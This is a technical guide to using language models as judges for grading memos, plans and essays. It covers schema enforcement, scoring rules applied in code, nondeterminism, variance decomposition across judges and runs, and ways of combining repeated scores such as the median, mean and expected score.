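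An answer can be valid JSON and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on filling JSON fields from source material. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test with three models, having the provider enforce the schema changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. With enforcement, GPT-5.4's share of valid answers fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. A grading program should therefore check every answer against the schema, even if the provider promises to enforce it.

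### Does JSON make a judge worse?

Several studies since 2024 have reported that models reason less well when they have to answer in a fixed format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, looked for the cause by testing ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. The six models with downloadable weights all lost accuracy on average. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format, before any software enforced it. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

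Nguyen and colleagues compared enforced and unenforced output under identical prompts, and enforcement matched or improved accuracy. They attribute the losses in earlier studies mainly to unequal prompts. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement could lower accuracy. On three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the reasoning stays the same, and a strict format may change what a small model writes before its answer.

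None of these experiments measured grading. A researcher who uses a recent commercial model as a judge has little reason to expect harm from enforcing JSON, but one who uses a small open model should test it by grading the same fifty or so documents with and without enforcement and comparing both sets of scores with human ones. If enforcement makes the scores worse, the judge can write its assessment in prose and a second request can convert that to JSON.

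### Reason first or score first

The judge commonly writes its reason before the score, since a reason written afterwards cannot affect the score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides some support for this order. Most judges became less consistent when they gave no explanation before the verdict, although a few of the best models stayed stable on the harder material.

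Newer results partly favour the opposite order, with the verdict before the critique. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two fairly small models decide whether medical and scientific answers met various criteria. The judges were most accurate with the verdict first in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, their critiques also supported their verdicts more often than when the critique came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. However, accuracy was measured against verdicts chosen by a majority vote of three larger models, not by people. The better match between critique and verdict is also weak evidence of quality, because a judge that has already written "true" can write a critique to fit.

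*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that its judge agreed more closely with human annotators when the score came before the explanation. Since the researchers needed only the score, they could drop the explanation, which cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. But the judge was rating short passages on a scale from 0 to 2, which is much easier than grading a plan.

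The order probably matters less with current reasoning models, which reason before they write the visible answer. The amount of reasoning may not matter much either when the request contains a correct answer. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's checking task, lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy nor leniency. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that written reasoning adds less when the prompt contains detailed criteria.

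Either order is defensible, but a study should keep to one. In both cases, a reason is useful because it can help a person find a misreading. It doesn't prove how the judge arrived at the score, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that models' explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

### Adding up the score in code

In the Argentine experiment, GPT-5-mini never calculated a total. It first listed every action that a reply proposed. It then gave each action three scores: 0 or 1 for whether it addressed the root cause of the problem, 0 to 2 for how specific it was, and 0 or 1 for whether it was realistic. The prompt told the judge not to pick the best action. Ordinary code did that, using this rule:

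- If no action addresses the root cause, the solution scores 0.
- Otherwise, the solution scores the highest value of 1 + specificity + realism among the actions that do address the root cause.

Suppose a cafeteria is losing customers because one branch runs out of food before lunch, and a participant replies:

> We should launch a loyalty card on 1 March that gives customers every tenth coffee free. We should also send more food to the branch.

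The judge might return these scores:

| Action | Root cause | Specificity | Realism | 1 + specificity + realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty card | 0 | 2 | 1 | Does not qualify |
| More food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The solution scores 3 out of 4. The loyalty card is the more specific idea, but it has nothing to do with the shortage, so its detail earns no points. A program that took the highest number in each column would wrongly give the reply a 4. If the participant had proposed only the loyalty card, the solution would score 0.

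The code then adds as many as 6 points for the three questions about the problem. If the participant earned 4 of them, the content score is 7 out of 10. The judge scores the writing separately, also out of 10, and content counts for two thirds of the total. With a writing score of 8, the overall score is (2 × 7 + 8) ÷ 3, or about 7.3. Another rule sets the writing score to 0 when a reply has no correct content and is shorter than 200 characters.

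A current model could probably apply these rules correctly most of the time, but it generates the total from token probabilities, so the total may not match the separate scores. Code gives the same result every time and takes almost no computing time. Researchers can also correct a rule or try different weights without rerunning the judge.

A wrong score still affects the total when code does the adding, though, and some rules make the effect larger. If the judge missed that sending more food addresses the shortage, the solution's score would fall from 3 to 0 and the overall score from 7.3 to 5.3. A mistake about whether the same action was realistic would lower the overall score by only 0.7. People checking a sample of the judge's work should therefore start with the root-cause verdicts.

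### One request or one per criterion

GPT-5-mini returned all the scores for a reply in one answer. Rao and Callison-Burch's software instead sends a separate request for each criterion by default. Separate requests reduce the risk of a halo effect, where a general impression of the document affects every score. They also cost less than one might expect, partly because providers can reuse their processing of text repeated across requests.

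The choice often makes little difference. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models both ways on material from seven benchmarks with human scores. The figures changed somewhat, but the main conclusions about how the models compared with cheaper classifiers did not. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models scored graduate students' academic writing on nine criteria. Their scores tended to agree slightly more with human scores when they scored each criterion separately.

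Separating the questions can also make a rating less accurate. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna judged explanations of why a request had been denied. It was asked whether following the explanation would get the request approved, and then how good the explanation was. The chance that an explanation that would work got a higher quality rating than one that wouldn't was 94% when the quality question came right after the outcome question, and 89% when the judge answered it alone. Answering the outcome question first seems to have made the judge give more weight to whether the explanation would work. But the quality rating then partly repeated the first answer, which is a drawback for anyone who wants two separate measurements.

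### Judging 57 rules at once

Long lists of criteria bring a different problem. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used six judge models to check whether AI systems had broken any of 57 rules in 500 conversations. The rules were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Each judge checked each conversation against all the rules in one request, and also against each rule in a separate request.

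In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

To measure this, Liao and colleagues count "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so a judge's verdict on the whole set should equal its highest verdict on any single rule. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation when the two differ. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57.

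When the judges had to list a verdict for each rule in JSON before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The differences therefore came from their verdicts on individual rules, not from how they combined them. Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change between the two settings, nearly always towards leniency in the long list. Requiring the judges to list their verdicts didn't reliably fix this, as it made three of them more consistent and two less.

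The separate verdicts may have been wrong. There was no answer key to compare them with, and checking rules one at a time gives a judge many chances to report a violation that isn't there. If this happens in 1% of checks, and the errors are independent, about 2% of faultless conversations will get at least one false alarm with two rules, and about 44% will with 57 rules. Part of the growth in inconsistency may therefore come from overly strict separate checks.

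Other rules can also change what a rule reasonably means. In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, an AI system tells someone who is slightly drunk to take the wheel from a much drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when the prompt contained only that rule, but not when it contained all 57, including one about preventing imminent harm. The second verdict may still be wrong, but it isn't obviously an oversight.

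Liao and colleagues got more consistent judgments by changing the judge or the rules. Extra training cut one judge's inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. They also had a model rewrite the rules to state which ones took priority and where exceptions applied. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations consistent, but made 4.0% inconsistent.

A rubric with four graded criteria is very different from a list of 57 rules, and nobody has repeated this experiment on memos or plans. One request is probably fine for a short rubric. If a criterion can decide the whole score, such as whether an action addresses the root cause, researchers should give it its own request or at least compare the two methods on a sample. They should also use the same method throughout a study, because moving criteria into a longer list could raise scores without any change in the documents.

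### When a request goes wrong

If a judge returns a 7 on a scale from 1 to 5, or leaves out a field, the program should reject the answer and ask again. Changing the 7 to a 5 would hide the fact that the judge may have been using a ten-point scale throughout. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five judges, retries a failed request up to three times.

If the retries also fail, the researchers have to decide how to count the missing score. *BLUEX v2* counts grading errors as 0, so an answer loses points when the grading fails. Suppose a plan meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria, fails two and has no verdict on the last. Counting the missing verdict as 0 gives 70% and leaving that criterion out gives 78%, but grading the plan again is better than either.

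The program can also misread a valid answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) considered calculating scores from the probabilities of the first token the judge wrote. This method assumes that any number up to 100 is a single token, but the judge wrote one digit at a time. A score of 85 would have become an 8, and every response would have fallen below the cut-off without any error message. The problem turned up in a test before the main grading, and the paper switched to schema-constrained output, although the scores then came back as round numbers.

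Text that gets cut off is harder to notice, because the answer can still be valid JSON. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports an impossibly low accuracy of 27.2% for a Qwen model, whose reasoning had been cut short. The document can also be cut off. If the program drops the last two pages of a report, where the recommendations are, a strict judge will correctly find none in the text it received and give them 0. The program should compare the length of the text it sends with the original, and flag any document that exceeds the length limit.

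Tables and charts cause trouble even when the judge receives them in full. In the Argentine experiment, the judge had to interpret the report's chart and table before it could assess whether a participant had read them correctly. An independent researcher the team hired to build a different grading system had GPT-5.1 Pro prepare a fact sheet for each version of the task, listing the root cause, other important facts and common misreadings. The judge then used the same facts for every reply instead of interpreting the chart each time. But an error in the fact sheet would affect the grading of every reply in the same way, and repeated grading would never reveal it, so someone has to check the sheet against the original chart and table before grading starts.

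## Repeated grading: which errors it removes and which it leaves

Grading a document again can remove only the errors that change from one run to the next. The benefit of extra runs therefore depends on how much of the error in a score is due to chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this for 12 judges on student essays. Chance accounted for about 8% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for about 32%.

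### Why runs differ, even at temperature 0

Most of the variation between runs usually comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each chatbot reply at temperature 0.7. At least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same reply. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

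Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model's grades repeatable, although *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many grading workflows assume it does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often judges' verdicts flipped when they answered the same question repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate at temperature 0 was still 50%.

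The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

A language model's raw number for each token comes from a huge number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why their order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

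To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked an open Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers made the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. A judge that writes several paragraphs before its score has many more chances to diverge than one that writes only a number.

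Researchers who run a model on their own servers can use the same fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models. This version slows SGLang by about 34% on average. People who use a model through a company's service generally can't control the batches. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, doesn't solve this problem, because the seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

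SGLang's version also accepts a separate seed for each request, so a researcher can grade every document with seeds 1, 2 and 3 at a temperature above 0 and get three different runs that others can reproduce exactly. This seems better than temperature 0 for a study that needs repeated runs and reproducible results.

### What makes runs independent

Averaging scores from repeated runs reduces chance errors because they partly cancel out. This works best if the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect another's. Each run should therefore be a new request that contains the rubric and the document but no earlier score.

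Asking a judge to grade a document again in the same conversation does not produce an independent score, because the first score is now part of the text the model continues and affects the probability of every token that follows. The judge may repeat the score, or change it because the request suggests that something was wrong. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested the effect of an earlier score by inserting random scores, unrelated to the document and below the acceptance threshold. Asking for three scores in a single answer also lets the earlier scores influence the later ones.

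If the chance errors of any two runs correlate at *r*, the variance of the average of *k* runs is:

run variance × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If the errors of repeated runs are independent, their correlation *r* is 0, and averaging three runs cuts the error variance to a third of a single run's. If *r* is 0.5, averaging three runs cuts it only to two thirds, and no number of runs can bring it below half. The scores will also look more consistent than they should, because the runs share part of their error.

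Repeat runs sometimes return a stored copy of the first answer instead of a new grading. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, initially found that 99.8% of repeat gradings were exact copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The service that connected the program to the models had stored each answer and sent it again. Anand noticed because the program recorded the identifier of every response. Any grading program should record these identifiers, and the researcher should check that they differ between repeat runs.

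### The four parts of a score

A simple model splits each score into four parts:

score = document quality + judge severity + judge's reaction to that document + chance

A judge's severity is the same for every document. The reaction is whatever makes the judge score a particular document higher or lower than its severity alone would, such as a preference for tables or a misreading of one paragraph. Chance is the part of the score that changes between runs.

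Suppose a plan deserves 14 points out of 22. The judge scores plans 2 points too low on average, but gives this one an extra point because it has a table. Without random variation between runs, the plan would score 13. Three runs might give 12, 13 and 14, with the 14 correct only by luck. Their average is 13, and with more runs the average would stay close to that, still about a point too low.

Averaging more runs by the same judge reduces only the chance error. The typical size of that error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so four runs halve it and sixteen cut it to a quarter.

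Running one judge repeatedly can't show how large the severity and reaction terms are, because they are the same in every run. Statistics that seem to measure a judge's reliability can also fail to detect them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a common measure of whether a test's yes/no items give consistent results. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. It therefore reflected the answers and the rubric, and gave almost no information about the judge's mistakes.

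Separating the terms requires several judges to grade the same documents several times. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and model raters of a Chinese language exam.

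### An audit of 12 judges

Sunkavalli's audit, published in August 2026, used this design on a larger scale. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, although only Sunkavalli's own records confirm the date. The audit covered 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Their totals run from 0 to 1,000 and add up five scores worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays on four topics from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had scored every essay.

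The judges were six versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of Amazon's Nova, two of Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen. They used the same rubric for each set of essays, returned their scores as JSON and graded every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. One Claude model became unavailable partway through and graded only the Portuguese essays. A limit of 100 tokens per answer left no room for reasoning before the score, which may have affected the results. The audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

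On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. This 219-point gap is more than one 40-point step on each of the five scores. Yet the two judges' scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. Choosing a judge by its correlation would therefore not reveal that another choice could move the average score by a fifth of the scale.

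The human scores for these essays are a rough standard, since they came from websites that correct practice essays and the data don't identify the raters. This makes it less certain that the judges were too harsh, but it doesn't affect the differences between the judges. The English essays provide a better comparison with people. On those essays, the judges' average scores were spread over 15–33% of the scale, depending on the topic, while the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will usually have a wider spread than two raters, but on a measure that allows for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

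Sunkavalli also had 11 of the judges regrade some essays at temperature 0 to find out how much of the variation between runs came from sampling. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of it, depending on the judge, and one judge gave identical scores every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature made harsh judges more consistent but barely changed how harsh they were, since no judge's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

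### One judge three times, or three judges once

This is how the variance in the Portuguese scores divides up:

| Source | Part of the score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | Document quality | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judge | Severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | Reaction | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | Reaction | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run | Chance | 1,877 | 7.8% |

"Judge by topic" measures how much a judge's severity changes from one essay topic to another, and "judge by essay" measures its reactions to individual essays. The two add up to 3,716.

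From these figures we can calculate dependability, the share of the variance in final scores that comes from the essays. With *m* judges and *k* runs by each, and an average of all the scores, it is:

dependability = essay ÷ (essay + (severity + reaction + chance ÷ *k*) ÷ *m*)

For one judge and one run, that is 14,552 ÷ (14,552 + 4,048 + 3,716 + 1,877), or 0.60. The next table compares other arrangements. Its last column shows the typical distance, in points out of 1,000, between an essay's score and the average score that all such judges would give it.

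| Arrangement | Requests per essay | Dependability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1 | 0.60 | 98 |
| One judge, three runs | 3 | 0.63 | 92 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | – | 0.65 | 88 |
| Three judges, one run each | 3 | 0.82 | 57 |
| Three judges, three runs each | 9 | 0.84 | 53 |

Grading each essay three times cuts the typical error by 6 points if one judge does all three gradings and by 41 points if three different judges do one each. Even an unlimited number of gradings by one judge would reduce the error much less than adding one grading from each of two other judges.

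If one judge grades every essay and only the ranking matters, the judge's severity can be left out of the calculation. Dependability is then 0.72 with one run, 0.77 with three and 0.80 with unlimited runs. Three judges with one run each do better, at 0.89.

These calculations treat the judges as a random draw from a population like the 12 in the audit, with independent errors. Real panels don't meet this condition. Three versions of Claude would probably make some of the same errors, so adding them would help less than the table suggests. The results also depend heavily on which judges make up the population. Anand used nine judges to compare AI systems on a set of chatbot questions called MT-Bench. Even with unlimited questions, a single judge could reach a reliability of only 0.60, but this limit rose to 0.80 after Anand excluded a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate.

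The task matters too, since the choice of judge made almost no difference in Lin's experiment with official answers. The figures for Portuguese essays are probably a better guide to grading memos and plans, but nobody has done this audit on workplace documents.

Dependability also measures consistency, not accuracy. The essay variance consists of every difference between essays that the judges agree on, even if they are all wrong. If all 12 judges overrate long essays, this shared mistake counts as essay quality and raises dependability. The judges also partly shared their severity, as 11 of the 12 gave lower scores than the human graders, and the average of all 12 was 88 points below the human scores. Adding more judges of the same kind would not close that gap, but comparing their scores with human scores on a sample of essays could correct much of it.

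The audit's judges hardly needed repetition to score consistently. Nine reached a dependability of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English topics, even the best judge's average over three runs was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other.

### How many runs to use

To choose a number of runs, a researcher can grade about 30 documents five times each, calculate the variance of each document's five scores and average these variances. This gives an estimate of the run variance. The number of runs needed is then:

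*k* = run variance ÷ *e*²

where *e* is the largest typical chance error the researcher will accept. With the audit's run variance of 1,877, keeping this error to 25 points out of 1,000 takes three runs, and keeping it to 10 points takes 19. Paying for 19 would make little sense if the scores need to mean the same thing whichever judge gives them, because severity and reactions would still leave a typical error of 88 points.

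A reasonable rule is to stop adding runs when chance adds no more than about a tenth to the error variance that repetition can't remove. In the audit, severity and reactions contribute 7,764 to that variance, so chance should add no more than 776. A single run has a chance variance of 1,877, and 1,877 ÷ 776 is 2.4, so three runs are enough. A researcher with only one judge can't estimate the variance that repetition leaves, but three runs is a sensible default for scores of single documents. Any remaining money is usually better spent on another judge or on human raters.

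One run is often enough for comparing groups, because chance errors also average out across documents. In an experiment with 100 essays per group on one topic, a single judge and the audit's variances, going from one run to three lowers the standard error of a group's average only from 13.8 to 13.3 points. Grading 300 essays per group once each takes the same number of requests and lowers it to 8.0, although collecting more essays costs much more than sending more requests.

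The number of runs can vary between documents. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed number of requests so that items whose scores vary more get more runs. A simple version is to grade everything three times, then add five or ten runs for documents whose scores differ or fall close to a pass mark. Two plans that both score 15 don't need more runs if the pass mark is 10.

### Finding the scores that need a second look

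Extra runs are most useful for finding documents that the judge can't score consistently, so that a person can read them. A few runs can easily miss these documents. In the earlier example of a borderline plan, where the judge has a 60% chance of giving a 3, a 35% chance of giving a 4 and a 5% chance of giving a 2, three runs will all agree 26% of the time, five runs 8% of the time, and ten runs less than 1% of the time.

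*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) tested this use of repetition on 46 students' answers to 130 programming questions. Three small models graded each answer 20 times. The researchers took the most common score as the result and the share of runs that gave it as the judge's certainty. If certainty was below 70%, they replaced the result with a score from one of four human graders, to simulate review by a teacher.

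Across the five assignments, this procedure saved 40–90% of the time needed to grade everything by hand. Pooling the three models' scores gave the best results. On the four assignments not used to set the threshold, the pooled scores, with human regrading, matched the score that the human graders gave most often about 93% of the time. The human graders matched it 91–95% of the time.

Repeated grading without human review had mixed results. The table shows how many students' final grades on the first assignment fell within the human graders' range. For that assignment, the researchers set a separate threshold for each model.

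| Model | One run | Most common of 20 runs | 20 runs and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7% | 9% | 61% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 48% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54% | 52% | 74% |

Repetition can't correct a harsh judge, but it can reduce underscoring caused by chance, which probably explains the large improvement for GPT-5-nano. Chance errors don't always average out to zero. If an answer deserves full marks, a chance error can only lower its score, so single runs will be too low on average, though the most common score can still be full marks. Korthals and colleagues found that voting over 20 runs reduced the underscoring but did not eliminate it.

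Voting improved GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy only slightly when the model's settings allowed little randomness, and much more when they allowed a lot. Repeating a request at temperature 0 mainly measures variation that arises on the server, not how borderline the score is.

The procedure can't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time. If a judge misreads an answer in the same way 20 times, its certainty is 100% and nobody will check the answer. On the later assignments, many wrong scores from the individual models had a certainty above the 70% threshold. In the journal version, Korthals and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with a more varied group of models that included the larger GPT-5. They suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary for this kind of grading. That is plausible for programming answers graded with a detailed list of deductions, but the study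 is weak evidence about essays or plans.

Disagreement between runs may not identify errors in essays at all. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* tested a similar procedure, using disagreement between models instead. On short physics questions with known answers, disagreement correlated with the size of the error at 0.85. Sending the 20% of answers with the most disagreement to a person would have caught 59% of the total error. On essays the correlation was −0.28, and picking essays by disagreement was worse than picking them at random. Since the human markers hardly agreed on the essays, some of the measured errors may have been the humans' own. For memos and plans, having people read a random sample of the documents with stable scores, as well as those with unstable scores, is therefore safer.

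## Median, mean and other ways to combine repeated scores

To find the median, a program puts a document's scores in order and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of scores is even. Graders choose it because one extreme score can't move it far. Suppose three runs give a plan 14, 15 and 3 out of 22, the last because the judge overlooked half the plan. The median is 14 and the mean is 10.7. If the bad run had given 0, the median would still be 14, but the mean would fall to 9.7.

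A median of three goes badly wrong only if at least two of the runs do. If 5% of runs go badly wrong, independently of one another, the chance of this is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Bad runs therefore decide the median for about 0.7% of documents, compared with 5% for a single run. With five runs, three would have to go wrong, and the figure drops to 0.1%. By contrast, every bad run shifts the mean, and at least one of three runs goes wrong for 14% of documents.

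If no run goes badly wrong and the chance errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the median is less precise than the mean. The median of three runs has 0.449 of a single run's variance, while the mean of three has 0.333, so the median of three runs is about as precise as the mean of 2.2 runs.

Whether the median is better than the mean depends on how common and how large the bad runs are. Suppose ordinary chance errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on the 22-point scale. Without bad runs, the typical error is 0.58 points for the mean of three scores and 0.67 for the median. If 5% of runs also come out 10 points too low, the typical error rises to 1.47 for the mean and 1.08 for the median. With bad runs that large, the median has the smaller typical error once about one run in 250 is bad. On a single criterion scored from 1 to 5, no run can be more than 4 points off,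 so the median's protection against bad runs matters less.

### Splits between neighbouring scores

On a whole-number scale, the median of an odd number of scores is always a whole number. Scores of 3, 3 and 4 have the same median as three 3s, although the 4 suggests slightly better work. The mean reflects this difference, rising from 3 to 3.33. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 raise the median by a full point, to 4, but raise the mean by only another third of a point, to 3.67.

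*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether this matters. Two judges scored AI systems' replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined five runs in three ways. These are the correlations with human scores when the judges had both a rubric and a reference answer:

| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 0 | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five runs | 0.647 | 0.625 |
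| Median of five runs | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five runs | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The differences are small, but the mean performed best in all 12 combinations of judge and prompt. The study's explanation is that when a judge's scores are split between 4 and 5, only averaging them can give a 4.5.

The mean also breaks ties, which helps when picking a winner. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four replies to each of 1,753 requests from 1 to 10. They counted the judge as correct only if the best reply alone had the highest score. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first three runs. The benefit should be smaller in a study that only needs a score for each document, because ties don't matter there.

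For most work products the mean seems the better default, as long as someone checks for outlying scores. A program can flag any document whose scores differ by more than, say, a quarter of the scale, and a researcher can then read the judge's reasons to find out why. Researchers should decide before grading what would justify replacing a run, or they may be tempted to discard scores that don't suit them.

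### The median of totals and the total of medians

When a rubric has several criteria, a program can take the median of each criterion and add these up, or add up each run and take the median of the totals. The results can differ:

| | Opportunities | Risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Run 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Run 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Median** | **3** | **3** | **8** |

The median of the totals is 8, but the medians of the two criteria add up to 6. With a pass mark of 7, the plan passes under the first method and fails under the second. The mean avoids this problem because averaging before or after adding gives the same result, 7.3.

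The median of totals and the total of medians are both defensible. With an odd number of runs, the median of totals is always the total from at least one run. The total of medians equals the sum of the criterion scores that a reader sees, so it is easier to explain to a student or an employee. A study has to state which method it used so that others can reproduce its totals from the individual runs.

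When a scoring rule has conditions, even the mean can depend on whether the program applies the rule before or after combining the runs. In the Argentine experiment, a proposed solution scored 0 unless one of its actions addressed the root cause of the problem. Suppose a solution scores 3, 3 and 0 in three runs because the judge rejected its only relevant action in the third. The mean is 2. If the program averaged the root-cause verdicts first, it would get 0.67, which the rule doesn't cover. With rules like this, the program should finish scoring each run before it combines them.

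A study with several judges must also choose the order in which to combine their scores, and *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) is a good model of how to report it. Three judges each rated every response three times. For numerical scores, the researchers averaged each judge's three ratings and then averaged across judges. For a categorical measure, they took the majority within each judge and then across judges, and recorded the result as indeterminate if there was no majority. The order can change the result. If two judges each vote yes twice and no once, and the third votes no three times, taking each judge's majority first gives yes by two to one, while pooling all nine votes gives no by five to four.

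### Averaging the judge's probabilities

Some services return the probability of each token the model could have written. A program can then multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected score. For the earlier borderline plan, with a 60% chance of a 3, 35% of a 4 and 5% of a 2, it is:

0.60 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.3

The most likely score and the median of this distribution are both 3.

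*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested these rules on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4o scored each reply separately from 1 to 9. The expected score identified the better reply 88.0% of the time, the median 84.6% and the most likely score 84.0%, with ties counting as half right. Ties explain nearly all of the 4.0-point gap between the expected score and the most likely score. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was right 72% of the time, compared with the 50% credit for a tie. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points.

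Later tests had similar results. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used small open models to grade summaries, dialogues, translations and other texts. The expected score usually matched human rankings better than the most likely score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare AI agents' attempts at computer tasks. Ordinary whole-number scoring produced ties in about 27% of comparisons. Using the probabilities of 20 score levels, instead of only the most likely level, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

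The expected score can't fully replace repeated runs if the judge writes its reasons before scoring. The explanation favours a particular score, and the probabilities describe only what would follow that explanation. Another run might produce a different explanation, which only repetition can reveal. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a brief explanation cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected score's lead over the most likely score shrank from 4.0 to 2.3 points.

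The calculation is simplest when each score is a single token, so Kwok and colleagues labelled their 20 levels with letters instead of numbers. Some leading models are offered without access to their probabilities. For those models, averaging several runs at a temperature above 0 is the easiest way to approximate the expected score.

### Votes and false alarms

On a yes/no criterion, the median of an odd number of runs is the majority vote. If a judge is right in 80% of independent runs, the majority vote of three runs is right 90% of the time, but if the judge is right in only 40%, the vote is right 35% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final score, whether or not that verdict is correct.

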